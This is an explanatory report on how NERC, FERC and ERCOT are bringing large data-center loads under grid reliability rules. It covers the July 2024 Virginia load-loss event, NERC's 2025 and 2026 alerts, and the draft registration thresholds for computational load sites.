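# Registration, Telemetry and Ride-Through Rules for Large Electricity Loads: NERC, ERCOT and the Question of AI Oversight

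## Who keeps the American grid stable, and why data centers became a concern

Mandatory reliability rules govern the high-voltage electricity grid of the United States. Until 2026 they applied to the companies that generate, carry and deliver power, and placed almost no duties on those that only consume it. The growth of data centers is changing that. NERC, the private non-profit corporation that writes and enforces grid reliability standards under federal supervision, has proposed to register large computing sites and to give their owners and operators reliability duties. ERCOT, which runs the separate grid serving most of Texas, has had rules for such sites in force since August 1, 2026. Together, the two sets of rules would require data centers to describe their equipment, send operating data to control rooms, record electrical disturbances and stay connected through brief ones. Some of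 these sites train advanced AI models, so the records could also interest a public body that oversees AI development, although grid engineers wrote the rules for other reasons.

### Balance, frequency, voltage and faults

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply the power that homes, factories and data centers use at the moment they use it, plus a few percent for losses along the way. Grid operators forecast demand, schedule power plants to meet it and correct the remaining error continuously.

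Frequency is the running measure of that error. North American grids use alternating current, which completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz), and the rhythm comes from heavy generators that all turn in step. When customers suddenly draw more than the turbines deliver, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning rotors, and every machine on the grid slows a little. When customers suddenly draw less, the surplus speeds the rotors up. To a first approximation, frequency *f* changes at the rate

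*df/dt* = 60 × (*G* − *D*) / (2*E*)

where *G* is total generation and *D* total demand, both in megawatts (MW), and *E* is the energy stored in all the rotors, in megawatt-seconds. Take an imaginary grid with 300,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. If 1,500 MW of demand vanished, frequency would start to climb at 0.15 Hz per second, until automatic controls throttled the turbines back. With twice the stored energy it would climb half as fast.

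Losing a data center raises the grid's frequency as much as losing a power station of equal size lowers it. Engineers have always planned for the loss of a power station. If frequency falls too low, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. High frequency is a less familiar danger. Protective relays disconnect generators that spin too fast, and if many disconnect together, the surplus of power becomes a shortage.

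Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies more from place to place. Engineers quote it "per unit", where 1.0 is the normal level for that part of the network and 0.9 is ten percent below it. Heavy power flows lower the voltage along a line, and utilities compensate with capacitor banks, which raise it. If a large load disconnects, the flows shrink but the capacitors stay connected, so voltage jumps. Excessive voltage strains insulation and can make more equipment disconnect.

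A fault is a short circuit, in which lightning, a fallen tree or a broken component gives current an unintended path. Nearby voltage collapses until relays detect the fault and circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a few sixtieths of a second. Most faults on overhead lines are momentary, so the breakers commonly close again automatically to test the line. If the fault is still there, voltage dips a second time for every customer nearby and the breakers open again. These dips are routine, and planners had long assumed that customers would see their lights flicker and keep drawing power.

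### The loss of 1,500 MW on July 10, 2024

At about 7:00 p.m. Eastern time on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The arrestor, a device that diverts surges to the ground, left a permanent short circuit when it failed. NERC's *Incident Review*, published on January 8, 2025, describes what followed. The breakers at each end of the line were set to try reclosing three times. Both ends made their first attempt together but their later attempts at different times, so power returned to the short-circuited line five more times.

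| Time (p.m.) | What happened on the line | Length of the voltage dip |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00:23.4 | Arrestor fails | 42 milliseconds |
| 7:00:23.9 | Both ends reclose together | 66 milliseconds |
| 7:00:39.2 | End A recloses a second time | 58 milliseconds |
| 7:00:44.6 | End B recloses a second time | 50 milliseconds |
| 7:01:39.6 | End A recloses a third time | 66 milliseconds |
| 7:01:45.0 | End B recloses a third time | 59 milliseconds |

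The utility's protection worked properly all six times, clearing each fault in two and a half to four cycles of the alternating current. During the faults, voltage in the surrounding area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of its nominal level. Over the 82 seconds, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers. That is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power, without any utility breaker disconnecting them, so NERC calls the loss customer-initiated.

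The loss was spread across many sites rather than concentrated at one. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a NERC presentation to an ERCOT task force, reports about 60 separate load points behind 25 to 30 substations. Losses at individual load points ranged from 2 MW to 85 MW, and dividing the total by 60 gives an average of about 25 MW. The total was large because dozens of facilities reacted to the same dip in much the same way at much the same time.

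The data centers reacted because of how they protect their servers. Uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) between the grid and the computers take over the instant grid voltage becomes abnormal. Some sites use central battery units of 2 to 5 MW each, while others use small ones of 3 to 4 kW in every rack. In both designs, the batteries carry the load through the voltage dip and return it to the grid soon after voltage recovers, so grid demand drops only briefly. In a rotary UPS, a flywheel supplies the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

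NERC learned only by talking to the data centers' owners that many sites have controls that count voltage dips. When a site reaches its limit, typically three dips within one minute, it switches to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it manually. On July 10 the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and did not return for hours. It was reasonable for the utility to retry its line and for the data centers to disconnect from a supply that kept failing, but nobody had studied the two settings together.

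The consequences were mild. Frequency across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of the continent east of the Rocky Mountains, rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 in roughly four minutes. Voltage peaked at 1.07 per unit, and operators switched off capacitor banks in the area to lower it. NERC judged that neither increase had put reliability at risk. The reconnection caused no significant trouble either, but NERC warned that a future one might, because if 1,500 MW of load returned all at once, generation would suddenly fall short by that amount. It therefore advised transmission operators to include limits in their agreements with large customers on how fast a site may increase its demand when it reconnects.

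The swing in frequency was small, but it caused alarm partly because the same loss would have moved frequency further on the much smaller Texas grid. The Eastern Interconnection, where it happened, is the largest grid on the continent and has an enormous mass of rotating machinery to absorb a shock. NERC also noted similar incidents on other interconnections, involving cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas equipment, and the number of data centers was rising quickly. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia tripped offline again. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported a loss of 3.8 gigawatts, about two and a half times the earlier loss.

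Grid operators also could not see the cause of the 1,500 MW loss, which they had not anticipated. It lay on the customers' side of the meter, in UPS controls that vendors had supplied and dip counters that data center companies had set. Bauer's slides show that NERC's analysts were puzzled when demand did not come back and learned why on a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry association. NERC's proposed remedies included computer models of how each large load responds to a disturbance, studies of how much demand a fault could take off the grid, and active monitoring for losses that coincide with faults. It left some questions open, including what counts as a large load and whether NERC should register such loads at all.

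### Who does what

Understanding the second of those questions requires knowing how responsibility for the American grid is divided, which is complicated even for American regulation.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency with five commissioners, is the top authority on grid reliability. It regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and it supervises the reliability of the bulk power system. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) gives the legal definition of that system: the facilities and control systems needed to operate an interconnected transmission network, together with the generation needed to keep that network reliable. The definition excludes the local wires that run along streets.

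NERC, not FERC, writes the reliability standards. NERC also monitors compliance and imposes penalties, subject to FERC's review. It delegates much of the daily work of auditing and enforcement to six regional entities. The regional entity for the ERCOT area is Texas RE, which is separate from ERCOT and audits it along with other companies.

Below them come the companies that do the physical work. NERC sorts these by function, and one company may hold several. Henry and Quigley (2026), in *Texas RE Update*, list fourteen functions, of which a handful will recur:

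- A transmission owner owns and maintains high-voltage lines and substations, and a transmission operator runs them and answers for the reliability of its local network.
- A transmission planner studies whether that network will hold up in future years. A planning coordinator, also called a planning authority, does so across a wider area and fits the individual plans together.
- A balancing authority keeps generation and demand matched within its territory from moment to moment.
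- A reliability coordinator watches over a whole region and can order the others to act in an emergency.
- A distribution provider supplies the wires between the transmission system and the final customer.

The rest of the list is mostly generator owners and operators, and bodies that share reserves or plan resources. It does not include the customers who use the electricity.

ERCOT's grid in Texas is not synchronized with neighboring grids and exchanges only modest amounts of power with them, through links that convert alternating current to direct current and back. Because most power sold within ERCOT never enters interstate commerce, FERC does not regulate most of ERCOT's rates or its market. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), a state agency, regulates them instead, overseeing ERCOT and approving its rules. ERCOT is the balancing authority and reliability coordinator for its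 region, and it also runs the wholesale market.

NERC's reliability standards apply in Texas as they do in Virginia. The federal regulation that Henry and Quigley quote requires every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system in the United States to register with NERC, except in Alaska and Hawaii. A data center in Texas could therefore face two sets of reliability requirements, one from ERCOT under state authority and one from NERC under federal law. Staff at the regional entity expect the two to help each other. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan*, called Texas a hotbed of large load activity and expected its experience to inform the rules for the continent.

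### How a reliability standard becomes binding

NERC's rules were voluntary for most of its history. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section required FERC to certify one organization to write mandatory standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006.

A new standard begins with a formal request. If NERC's Standards Committee accepts it, a team of industry experts drafts the standard, publishes the draft for comment and revises it. The industry then votes. Votes are weighted by segment so that no one type of company can dominate, and a standard needs two-thirds to pass. Large electricity users have long had their own segment, even though no standard applied to them. After the ballot, the text goes to NERC's board of trustees and then to FERC.

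FERC can approve a proposed standard or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. Under section 215(d)(5), FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter by a set date, but NERC chooses the wording. Once FERC approves, the standard becomes enforceable on the schedule in its implementation plan, and penalties can exceed a million dollars per violation per day.

The rules for solar farms, wind farms and batteries give an idea of how long new standards take. In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for such equipment in three batches. NERC petitioned for approval of the second batch, which contained five standards, on November 4, 2025 (FERC, 2026). FERC approved them in February 2026, according to a summary by Texas RE (2026). The process took more than two years from order to approval, but FERC's review took only three or four months of that.

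A company has to comply with an approved standard only if NERC's registry lists it under one of the functions the standard applies to. NERC's Rules of Procedure set the criteria for listing, and NERC also needs FERC's approval to change those rules. A data center that only bought power met none of the criteria. In a spring document describing its forthcoming alert on computational loads, NERC (2026) acknowledged that the entities behind those loads were not registered under the existing criteria. NERC sent the alert in May to companies already on the registry, which had to report on their dealings with such loads, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

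The registry had no category for large loads because it had never needed one. When demand consisted of millions of small customers, their individual choices averaged out, and the utility that served them could forecast the total and take responsibility for it. Section 215 does cover "users" of the bulk power system, and a site that takes hundreds of megawatts straight from a transmission line is plainly a user in the ordinary sense of the word. A data center company could still be registered if it owned a sizeable power plant or transmission equipment, but that registration would cover its generators or lines and not its computing load. Henry and Quigley told ERCOT's stakeholders in August 2026 that these existing criteria applied to large loads for now and that a new function was on its way.

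### From the task force to the November filing

FERC's order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on July 16 under docket number RD26-7-000, directed NERC to file one or more standards for computational loads by December 31, 2026. Computational load here means electricity demand from information technology equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware. FERC also told NERC to revise its registry criteria and said it expected the revisions by the same deadline. NERC must also submit a workplan for a second phase of standards by March 1, 2027.

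NERC had already promised to file by the end of 2026, and the order made that promise an obligation (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). FERC explained that the problem called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". As Wilson and colleagues note, the order placed no immediate duty on any data center because it addressed only NERC. FERC also accepted NERC's plan to start with what both call "essential actions". In slides for an ERCOT working group that August, NERC (2026) described the first phase as a foundation of process requirements that would draw on existing standards where possible and omit technical details that were still evolving or might differ between regions.

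The main dates run as follows.

- October 2024: NERC forms its Large Load Task Force, by the chronology in McCurry (2026), in *Expert Panel on Large Load Tools and Efforts*.
- January 8, 2025: NERC publishes its review of the Virginia event.
- February 2025: NERC's board directs the corporation to create an action plan for developing industry guidance on large loads, as NERC (2025) later told FERC.
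- September 2025: NERC issues the first of two alerts to utilities about large loads.
- October 23, 2025: The Secretary of Energy directs FERC to consider reforms to the way large loads connect to the transmission system. NERC files comments in support of prompt action on November 21.
- March 2026: NERC speeds up. The American Public Power Association (2026) traces the decision to a technical conference at which NERC presented utilities' answers to its first alert. On March 11 a NERC committee approves a white paper that finds existing standards inadequate for these loads; on March 18 the Standards Committee authorizes work on new ones; on March 20 NERC gives FERC its year-end target.
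- April 1, 2026: NERC posts draft registry criteria, with comments due by May 15.
- July 16, 2026: FERC issues its order.
- August 19 to September 18, 2026: NERC takes comments on revised registry criteria and on three new standards, which also go to a ballot.
- October 2026: The standards pass their final industry ballot. At that point, Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, noted, they still needed approval from NERC's board and from federal regulators.
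- November 2026: NERC submits its proposals to FERC. So, separately, does PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Northern Virginia, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

In early December 2026 the filing was pending, and no NERC standard yet applied to a data center as a consumer of power. Texas RE (2026) had estimated that FERC would approve the package in the first quarter of 2027. That seems plausible if FERC moves as fast as it did on the solar, wind and battery standards. Even then, owners and operators would not have to comply until the dates in each standard's implementation plan.

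## NERC's alerts to utilities in 2025 and 2026

NERC issued alerts in September 2025 and May 2026 that required companies on its registry to report on how they deal with large customers. An alert is a notice to registered companies about a problem on the bulk power system, which NERC sends under Rule 810 of its Rules of Procedure. NERC doesn't need a new standard, an industry ballot or FERC's approval to issue an alert, so it can send one within weeks. For the second alert, NERC scheduled a draft for April 7, 2026, comments from trade groups and FERC a week later, and publication on May 4.

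### What an alert obliges a company to do

*NERC Alert*, a short guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional entities, defines three levels of alert. A Level 1 alert, or industry advisory, provides information and requires no response. In a Level 2 alert, or recommendation to industry, NERC recommends specific actions, and recipients must respond. A Level 3 alert lists actions that NERC considers "essential" to reliability. Recipients must respond to it too, and NERC's board of trustees must approve it before NERC issues it. Level 3 alerts are rare, and NERC issued the first to prepare companies for cold weather.

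Recipients of the May 2026 alert had to acknowledge it in NERC's online system within one week and submit answers within three months. The recommended actions are voluntary at both alert levels. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), states that it "does not create a mandatory obligation to take the Essential Actions" and that companies will face no penalties for failing to take them. However, NERC can still penalize a company that breaks an existing standard by ignoring an essential action.

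Many accounts of the Level 3 alert wrongly described its recommended actions as mandatory. A headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* said the alert "mandates action", and Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks* reported that grid companies were required to implement seven actions. *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements*, from the regional entity MRO, made the same mistake, as did *Recent NERC Action Regarding Large Load* (2026), from New York's reliability council, NYSRC. NERC probably contributed to the confusion, because its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says registered entities "must implement" the seven actions, which contradicts the alert. Industrial Info Resources' *NERC Issues Heightened Alert Over Data Center Loads on US Power System* and Morgan Lewis got it right, and *Large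 Loads Action Plan*, a presentation by a NERC engineer (Dharmawardena, 2026), used the words "recommends" and "urged".

### The Level 2 alert of September 2025

NERC sent the first of the two alerts, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), on September 9, 2025, after analyzing several events in which more than 1,000 MW of large load had unexpectedly dropped off. It went to transmission owners, operators and planners, planning coordinators, balancing authorities, reliability coordinators, distribution providers and resource planners, who work out how much generation future demand will need. NERC did not send the alert to data center companies and only encouraged the recipients to work with them on the answers.

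The alert contained five recommendations:

- Transmission owners should write design and performance criteria for large loads into their connection requirements, including limits on how fast demand may change and an obligation to install high-speed recorders.
- Planners should study the effect of large loads with models that show how each load behaves during and after a fault.
- Transmission owners should test a site before it enters service, and again at each phase if it grows over several years.
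- Transmission owners should agree operating procedures and lines of communication with each site.
- Planners should include large loads in their forecasts of demand.

The alert was also a survey of 105 questions, with answers due on January 28, 2026. Transmission owners and distribution providers had 44 questions to answer, the two kinds of transmission planning body had 23, the operating bodies had 28, and resource planners had 10. Only 26 were yes-or-no questions, and nearly all the others required a description, a figure or a file. For example, NERC asked transmission owners how much load a single fault was allowed to disconnect and what recording devices they required at large sites. It asked planners whether their networks contained large loads whose behavior during a disturbance was unknown.

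Transmission owners and distribution providers that had large loads, or expected any by the end of 2027, also had to list them in a worksheet and attach the computer models they used to simulate them. Each company used its own formal definition of a large load if it had one. Otherwise, it used NERC's, which covers any commercial or industrial site that can pose a reliability risk. Companies that used NERC's definition, or whose own definition had no minimum size, listed only loads of 20 MW or more.

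NERC published an aggregated report on the answers in March 2026. The trade publication RTO Insider (2026) summarized the report as showing that most respondents had not met the recommendations. According to Dharmawardena's slides, many companies had no specific procedures for large loads, and many had no process for coordinating protection settings (the thresholds at which equipment disconnects) with transmission owners and distribution providers. Many were also waiting for, or working with, another body, usually the independent system operator that runs the grid across several utilities' territories.

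*Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, Felter's article for the regional entity MRO, lists further gaps from the report. Connection agreements lacked design and performance criteria, models were inadequate, few devices recorded how large loads behaved in disturbances, and forecasts captured those loads poorly. Registered companies also generally lacked direct communication with the owners and operators of large loads, which made it harder to obtain modeling data, test new sites and check how a site had responded to a fault. NERC had faced the same problem after the Virginia event of July 2024.

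"Many entities" is an imprecise measure, though, because a rural utility with no data centers counts the same as a utility that serves dozens, and only the second one's missing procedures endanger the grid today. NERC acknowledged in the report that companies with no computational load, and none expected within two years, might not find the proposed actions useful. Reliance on a system operator is also ambiguous. A utility may answer "no" because the operator does the studies, or each may be waiting for the other, in which case nobody is doing them.

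The demand forecasts need even more caution. Respondents projected their large loads to the end of 2028 and 2030, and according to Morgan Lewis, NERC found that computational load could increase exponentially over the next four years. But RTO Insider reported that NERC warned the projections were uncertain because respondents defined "large load" and "forecast" differently. The survey's design made this likely, since a utility whose own definition started at 75 MW could leave out a 50 MW site that a neighbor without a definition had to list. A transmission owner and the distribution provider it supplies might also both have listed the same site. The answers are therefore good evidence that utilities expected rapid growth, but weaker evidence of how much load will be added.

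NERC immediately drew on the results for its registration criteria, including the size threshold, and for its new standards. It also cited them as grounds for a Level 3 alert, so that "risk mitigation starts right away," as the American Public Power Association quotes NERC, while the slower registration and standards processes ran.

### The seven essential actions of May 2026

NERC's board voted for the second alert on April 16, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). The second alert covered only computational loads, while the 2025 alert had covered all large loads, including arc furnaces and plants that make hydrogen. NERC also dropped distribution providers and resource planners from the list of recipients.

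Action 1 concerns models. Planners should draw up a detailed list of the data they need from computational loads, and transmission owners should make that list part of their connection requirements. As a minimum, planners should use a simulation model called PERC1, short for "power electronic reconnecting and ceasing", or one at least as capable. They should collect seven kinds of data:

- minimum and maximum demand in each season, with forecasts if the site will grow;
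- how computing and cooling equipment respond to a disturbance, including the settings of uninterruptible power supplies;
- the share of demand that comes from information technology rather than cooling and other equipment;
- the fastest expected rise and fall in demand, in megawatts per minute;
- the settings that disconnect the site or switch it to backup power, and the voltage and timing at which it returns;
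- generation on the site and the circumstances in which it will run;
- what the site is for: ordinary computing and storage, AI training, inference (running finished AI models) or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages if it does several.

The last item is there because different uses may need different sets of model data. It is also the only item that would directly show a planner that a site trains AI.

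Under Action 2, planners should use this information to work out how much more load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable. They should also add cases where computational loads drop off together, as they did in Virginia, to their list of credible emergencies, and tell balancing authorities how many megawatts of load would be lost.

Action 3 concerns the term "qualified change", which existing standards use for a site change large enough to require new studies. Each planning coordinator writes its own definition. NERC wanted the definitions to cover growth in computational load, changes to the settings or configuration of a site's electrical and computing equipment, and conversion to a significantly different use, such as turning a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility. Changes to settings matter because they can alter how a site responds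 to a fault, even if the site builds nothing and uses no more power.

Under Action 4, transmission owners should test a site before it goes into service and check that the model matches what the developer built. Where possible, they should run the site at full load and at no load, and raise and lower the voltage by ten percent, with the computing equipment installed and working. Once the site is connected, they should verify that both sides have the same diagrams, ratings and data.

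Under Action 5, planners and transmission owners should improve the grid's side of the connection so that faults that relays clear normally do not cut off computational loads unnecessarily. But NERC excluded customer-initiated reductions from the losses these improvements should prevent, and the whole loss in Virginia was customer-initiated. For such reductions, planners should obtain the sites' protection settings and use them to assess how the sites would respond, and transmission owners should work with customers "where possible" to improve ride-through, up to the limits of the equipment. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026), a set of slides by NERC's chief engineer, summarizes the goal as "No load decrease for typically cleared faults", which is stricter than the alert.

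The remaining two actions cover recording and communication. Under Action 6, transmission owners should install devices that record continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when triggered by a disturbance, or get access to the customer's existing devices. They should share the recordings with planners, reliability coordinators, regional entities and NERC on request. Under Action 7, grid operators should be able to contact each computational load directly and should issue instructions to prevent emergencies. NERC added a non-binding recommendation that the sites comply.

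The seven actions were advisory in May 2026, but some binding form of each is proposed or under discussion in the standards and ERCOT rules that later sections describe.

### The 33 questions, and the answers

The Level 3 questionnaire was much shorter than the previous one, with nine questions for every recipient. In seven of them, recipients rated how much work each action would take, from "low effort" to "cumbersome", or marked the action as not applicable. In the eighth, they said whether they would need help from another firm or a regulator. The ninth was a space for comments.

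The other 24 questions came in eight sets of three, each for companies with particular functions. The first question in a set asked whether the company's current practice included a given action. Companies could answer yes, no with plans to change, or no without such plans. Those with plans then had to choose 2026, 2027, 2028 or later, and those without had to explain why. The final version required more explanation from companies with no plans to change than NERC's April draft, which had 30 questions and a single space for free text.

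This is a reasonable way to track progress across the industry, since NERC can count how many companies have adopted each action and when the rest expect to. The counts will be rough, because Action 1 includes seven kinds of data as well as requirements for the model, and a planner who collects only five of the seven must still answer yes or no. NERC did not request documents to support a "yes", although in 2025 it had asked transmission owners to attach the relevant passages of their connection requirements. None of the 33 questions required a figure in megawatts or the name or purpose of a site. The alert urged planners to find out which customers train AI, but NERC did not ask them to report that information.

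Answers to the Level 3 alert were due on August 3, 2026, and NERC's rules require it to give FERC an anonymized report on them. A public report on the Level 2 answers appeared within about seven weeks of that alert's deadline. No such report on the Level 3 answers seems to have appeared by early December, four months after the deadline. NERC may have reported to FERC privately, but the public record does not yet show how many companies adopted the seven actions.

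### What utilities can report about their customers

For both alerts, NERC questioned utilities, which answered from whatever their customers had told them. The answers are good evidence of whether a utility has a written procedure, has a recorder at a site, and knows how the site will react to a fault. They are poorer evidence about the data centers themselves. A utility can truthfully report that it has a model of a site, but if the site's owner has since changed a setting, the model is wrong and the utility has no way of knowing.

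NERC's most specific information came from the Level 2 worksheets and model files, which covered particular sites rather than a utility's general practice. NERC keeps these confidential under its rules and promised to share the responses with FERC in aggregate. Outsiders therefore see themes and totals that they cannot check against the underlying entries.

NERC did address data center companies directly in a guideline on the risks of large loads, published on May 1, 2026. Its recommendations are for those companies and their equipment manufacturers as well as for utilities, and following them is also voluntary. Lauby counted over 850 comments on the preliminary draft. NERC also supplied a questionnaire that planners can use to collect a data center's details in a standard form.

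A utility can make the answers a condition of connecting a new site. It has less leverage over a site already running under an older agreement, unless that agreement lets it ask for more. NERC seems to have expected some refusals. In the 2025 survey, it asked transmission owners how large loads supplied their modeling data, and told those whose customers did not provide the data to enter "Unable to gather".

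## Which sites must register, and who is responsible for them

NERC can impose reliability duties only on companies that belong on its registry, so its alerts reached data centers only through the utilities that serve them. The registration criteria sent to FERC in November 2026 would add the companies that own and run large computing sites to the registry.

### What registration does

NERC's compliance registry lists companies and the functions each one performs. Section 500 of NERC's Rules of Procedure, quoted by Henry and Quigley, says the registry's purpose is "to clearly identify those entities that are responsible for compliance" with approved standards. Registration is not a license, and a data center would not need NERC's permission to open or expand.

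Federal regulation makes companies responsible for registering. In practice, NERC also looks for companies that affect reliability and notifies those that must comply, as Dharmawardena described in June 2026. A company that thinks it should not be registered can ask for an exception.

Once NERC lists a company under a function, the company must follow every standard that names that function, starting on the dates in the implementation plans. The regional entity can audit the company, make spot checks between audits and require it to certify its own compliance. The company therefore has to keep evidence of what it did and when, which is often a large part of the work. FERC usually leaves enforcement to NERC, but said in its July order that it can also enforce approved standards independently.

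The law firm Steptoe estimated the penalty FERC could have imposed if a standard against sudden losses of load had existed in July 2024 and FERC had held one data center company responsible for the 1,500 MW loss in Virginia. Under FERC's Penalty Guidelines, the penalty would be $17.5 million, which a solid compliance program could reduce by half or more. This gives a sense of scale, but it is not a forecast for 2027. None of NERC's first three standards requires a site to stay connected through a fault, so a data center could disconnect as the Virginia sites did without breaking a ride-through rule. The Virginia loss was also spread over about 60 load points, so it seems unlikely that one company could have been held responsible for all of it.

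### Data centers that own power plants or lines

Data center companies that own generation or transmission equipment can already belong on the registry, and Henry and Quigley listed the functions that could apply to them.

A company is a generator owner if it owns and maintains generating facilities that belong to the bulk electric system, NERC's detailed list of the equipment that its standards cover. NERC has extended the category to owners of smaller solar, wind or battery plants, which connect through inverters. Those plants must total at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) and deliver their power to a common connection point at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more. The system linking them to that point must exist mainly to deliver their output, so batteries that only back up servers would presumably not count. Whoever runs such plants is a generator operator.

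A data center company that owns a high-voltage line or substation could be a transmission owner, and one that supplies other customers through its own wires could be a distribution provider. A narrow version of the distribution provider function covers companies that own or control the relays that cut off customers when frequency falls too low.

The owner of a very large power plant does not always have to register. NERC's definition of the bulk electric system excludes generators on the customer's side of the retail meter if they send no more than 75 megavolt-amperes to the grid and the customer has a proper arrangement for backup power. A data center could therefore run several hundred megawatts of gas turbines for its own use and stay unregistered. If it did register, NERC could examine the settings that disconnect its turbines but would have no standard for those that disconnect its servers.

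### The definitions compared

NERC published two versions of its criteria for computing sites in 2026. The April draft, which ERCOT's *NERC Update* (2026) summarizes, created one new type of company, the computational load entity, defined as "the end-user or the entity that hosts end-users" that receives power for computational load. A computational load entity had to register if it met three tests of size, voltage and computing equipment.

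In August, NERC replaced this with a definition of a place and two types of company responsible for it. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, a presentation by an employee of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, reproduces the text. A Computational Load Site consists of one or more buildings, structures or installations at a single location and has to satisfy two conditions:

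- It "primarily contains information technology infrastructure" used for software applications and services, for "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery", for cryptocurrency mining, or for other computing at a data center.
- Its electricity comes through equipment that is connected to the bulk power system.

A Computational Load Owner owns and maintains such a site, and a Computational Load Operator operates it. Both must register if the site meets the size and voltage thresholds.

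ERCOT's term "Large Load" is older and broader. It covers one or more facilities, in any industry, at a single site with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW. According to Brinckman, the threshold came from a change to ERCOT's market rules, NPRR1234, which the PUCT approved on May 15, 2025. Senate Bill 6 then made the 75 MW threshold Texas law on June 20, 2025.

| | NERC, April 2026 draft | NERC, August 2026 draft | ERCOT, in force |
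|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 20 MW | 50 MW | 75 MW |
| How to measure it | Combined connected load capability | Total connected load of the site | Combined peak demand at the site |
| Minimum voltage | 60 kV | 100 kV | None |
| Points of connection | A single one | One or more | One or more |
| Computing | At least 1 MW | The site's primary contents | No test |
| Result | Registration as a computational load entity | Registration as owner, operator or both | Duties as a Large Load, without NERC registration |

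NERC's and ERCOT's megawatt figures are not directly comparable. In ordinary engineering usage, connected load is the total that all the equipment at a site could draw, while peak demand is the most the site actually draws at once. Connected load is nearly always higher, because spare servers and backup chillers rarely run at full power together. A site can therefore reach NERC's 50 MW while consuming less power than it would need to reach 50 MW under ERCOT's definition. NERC also counts the whole site, including cooling, so the servers alone may draw much less than the threshold.

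The voltage test applies to the equipment that supplies the site. Many data centers take power at a fairly low voltage from a utility-owned substation that connects to a high-voltage line. The test's wording suggests that it covers these sites too. The draft standards also allow for a utility to own the main transformer, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026).

NERC's text lists AI training as one of several examples. An AI laboratory's training cluster and a bank's data center of the same size would have the same status, so a company's registration as a "Computational Load Owner" would not show which of the two it owned.

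ERCOT separates computing from other industry in its ride-through rules. Its draft, which NERC (2026) reproduced for a technical conference in March, defined a Large Electronic Load as a Large Load where power-electronic equipment, specifically computational load, makes up at least half of the site's demand. ERCOT later renamed the category Large Computational Load.

### Why NERC chose 50 MW

NERC wanted the April draft to capture sites whose size and electrical behavior together pose a risk to the grid. According to ERCOT's summary, the 1 MW test was meant to exclude customers with only a trivial amount of computing equipment. The threshold was low enough that a steelworks drawing 100 MW for its furnaces and housing a 1 MW server room would have passed all three tests.

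NERC (2026) presented the August draft as a response to comments on the first draft, and published its reply to those comments and its technical reasoning. The August draft more than doubled the size threshold, raised the voltage threshold and replaced the 1 MW test with the word "primarily", a change that excludes the steelworks.

According to Brinckman, NERC justifies the 50 MW threshold by how much load it would cover. NERC counted 41,827 MW of active data center load and expected another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW.

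| Threshold | Load covered | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW at 100 kV | 68,228 MW | 86% |
| 75 MW | 63,960 MW | 80% |

Adopting ERCOT's threshold would thus have reduced NERC's coverage by 4,268 MW, or about five percent of the load. If each of these sites is between 50 and 75 MW, there are between 57 and 85 of them, which is a modest number of extra sites to oversee for that much load.

The 50 MW threshold leaves out 11,274 MW of load at smaller sites, more than seven times the load that dropped off the grid in Virginia in 2024. These sites are presumably scattered over many regions, so one fault could not disconnect them all, but losing a cluster of them could still affect the local grid.

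The percentages are probably about right, but the exact megawatt figures are less reliable. Nearly half of the total is a forecast. The data come from NERC's alerts, in which utilities used different definitions of a large load, and from Aterio's commercial database. The result also depends on whether those sources count a campus as one site or several.

### Owner and operator

NERC's registration staff decided which facilities and companies the rules should cover, while a separate team of industry experts drafted the requirements for those companies. PJM's *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026) shows the two groups working in parallel, and by early July NERC expected to define two types of company instead of one.

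The split between owners and operators follows the way NERC treats power plants and transmission lines. An owner buys the equipment and controls its settings, so it is the natural source for a technical description of the site. An operator has staff on duty who can answer a call from a grid control room. One company can register as both, and a technology company that builds and runs its own data centers probably would.

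### Hard cases

Suppose a property company owns a building, a cloud company runs its electrical and cooling systems, and an AI developer rents the servers to train models. Under the April draft, the cloud company might have qualified for registration as a host and the developer as an end-user. Under the August draft, the property company is the owner and the cloud company is the operator. The developer does not have to register, even if it uses every server in the building.

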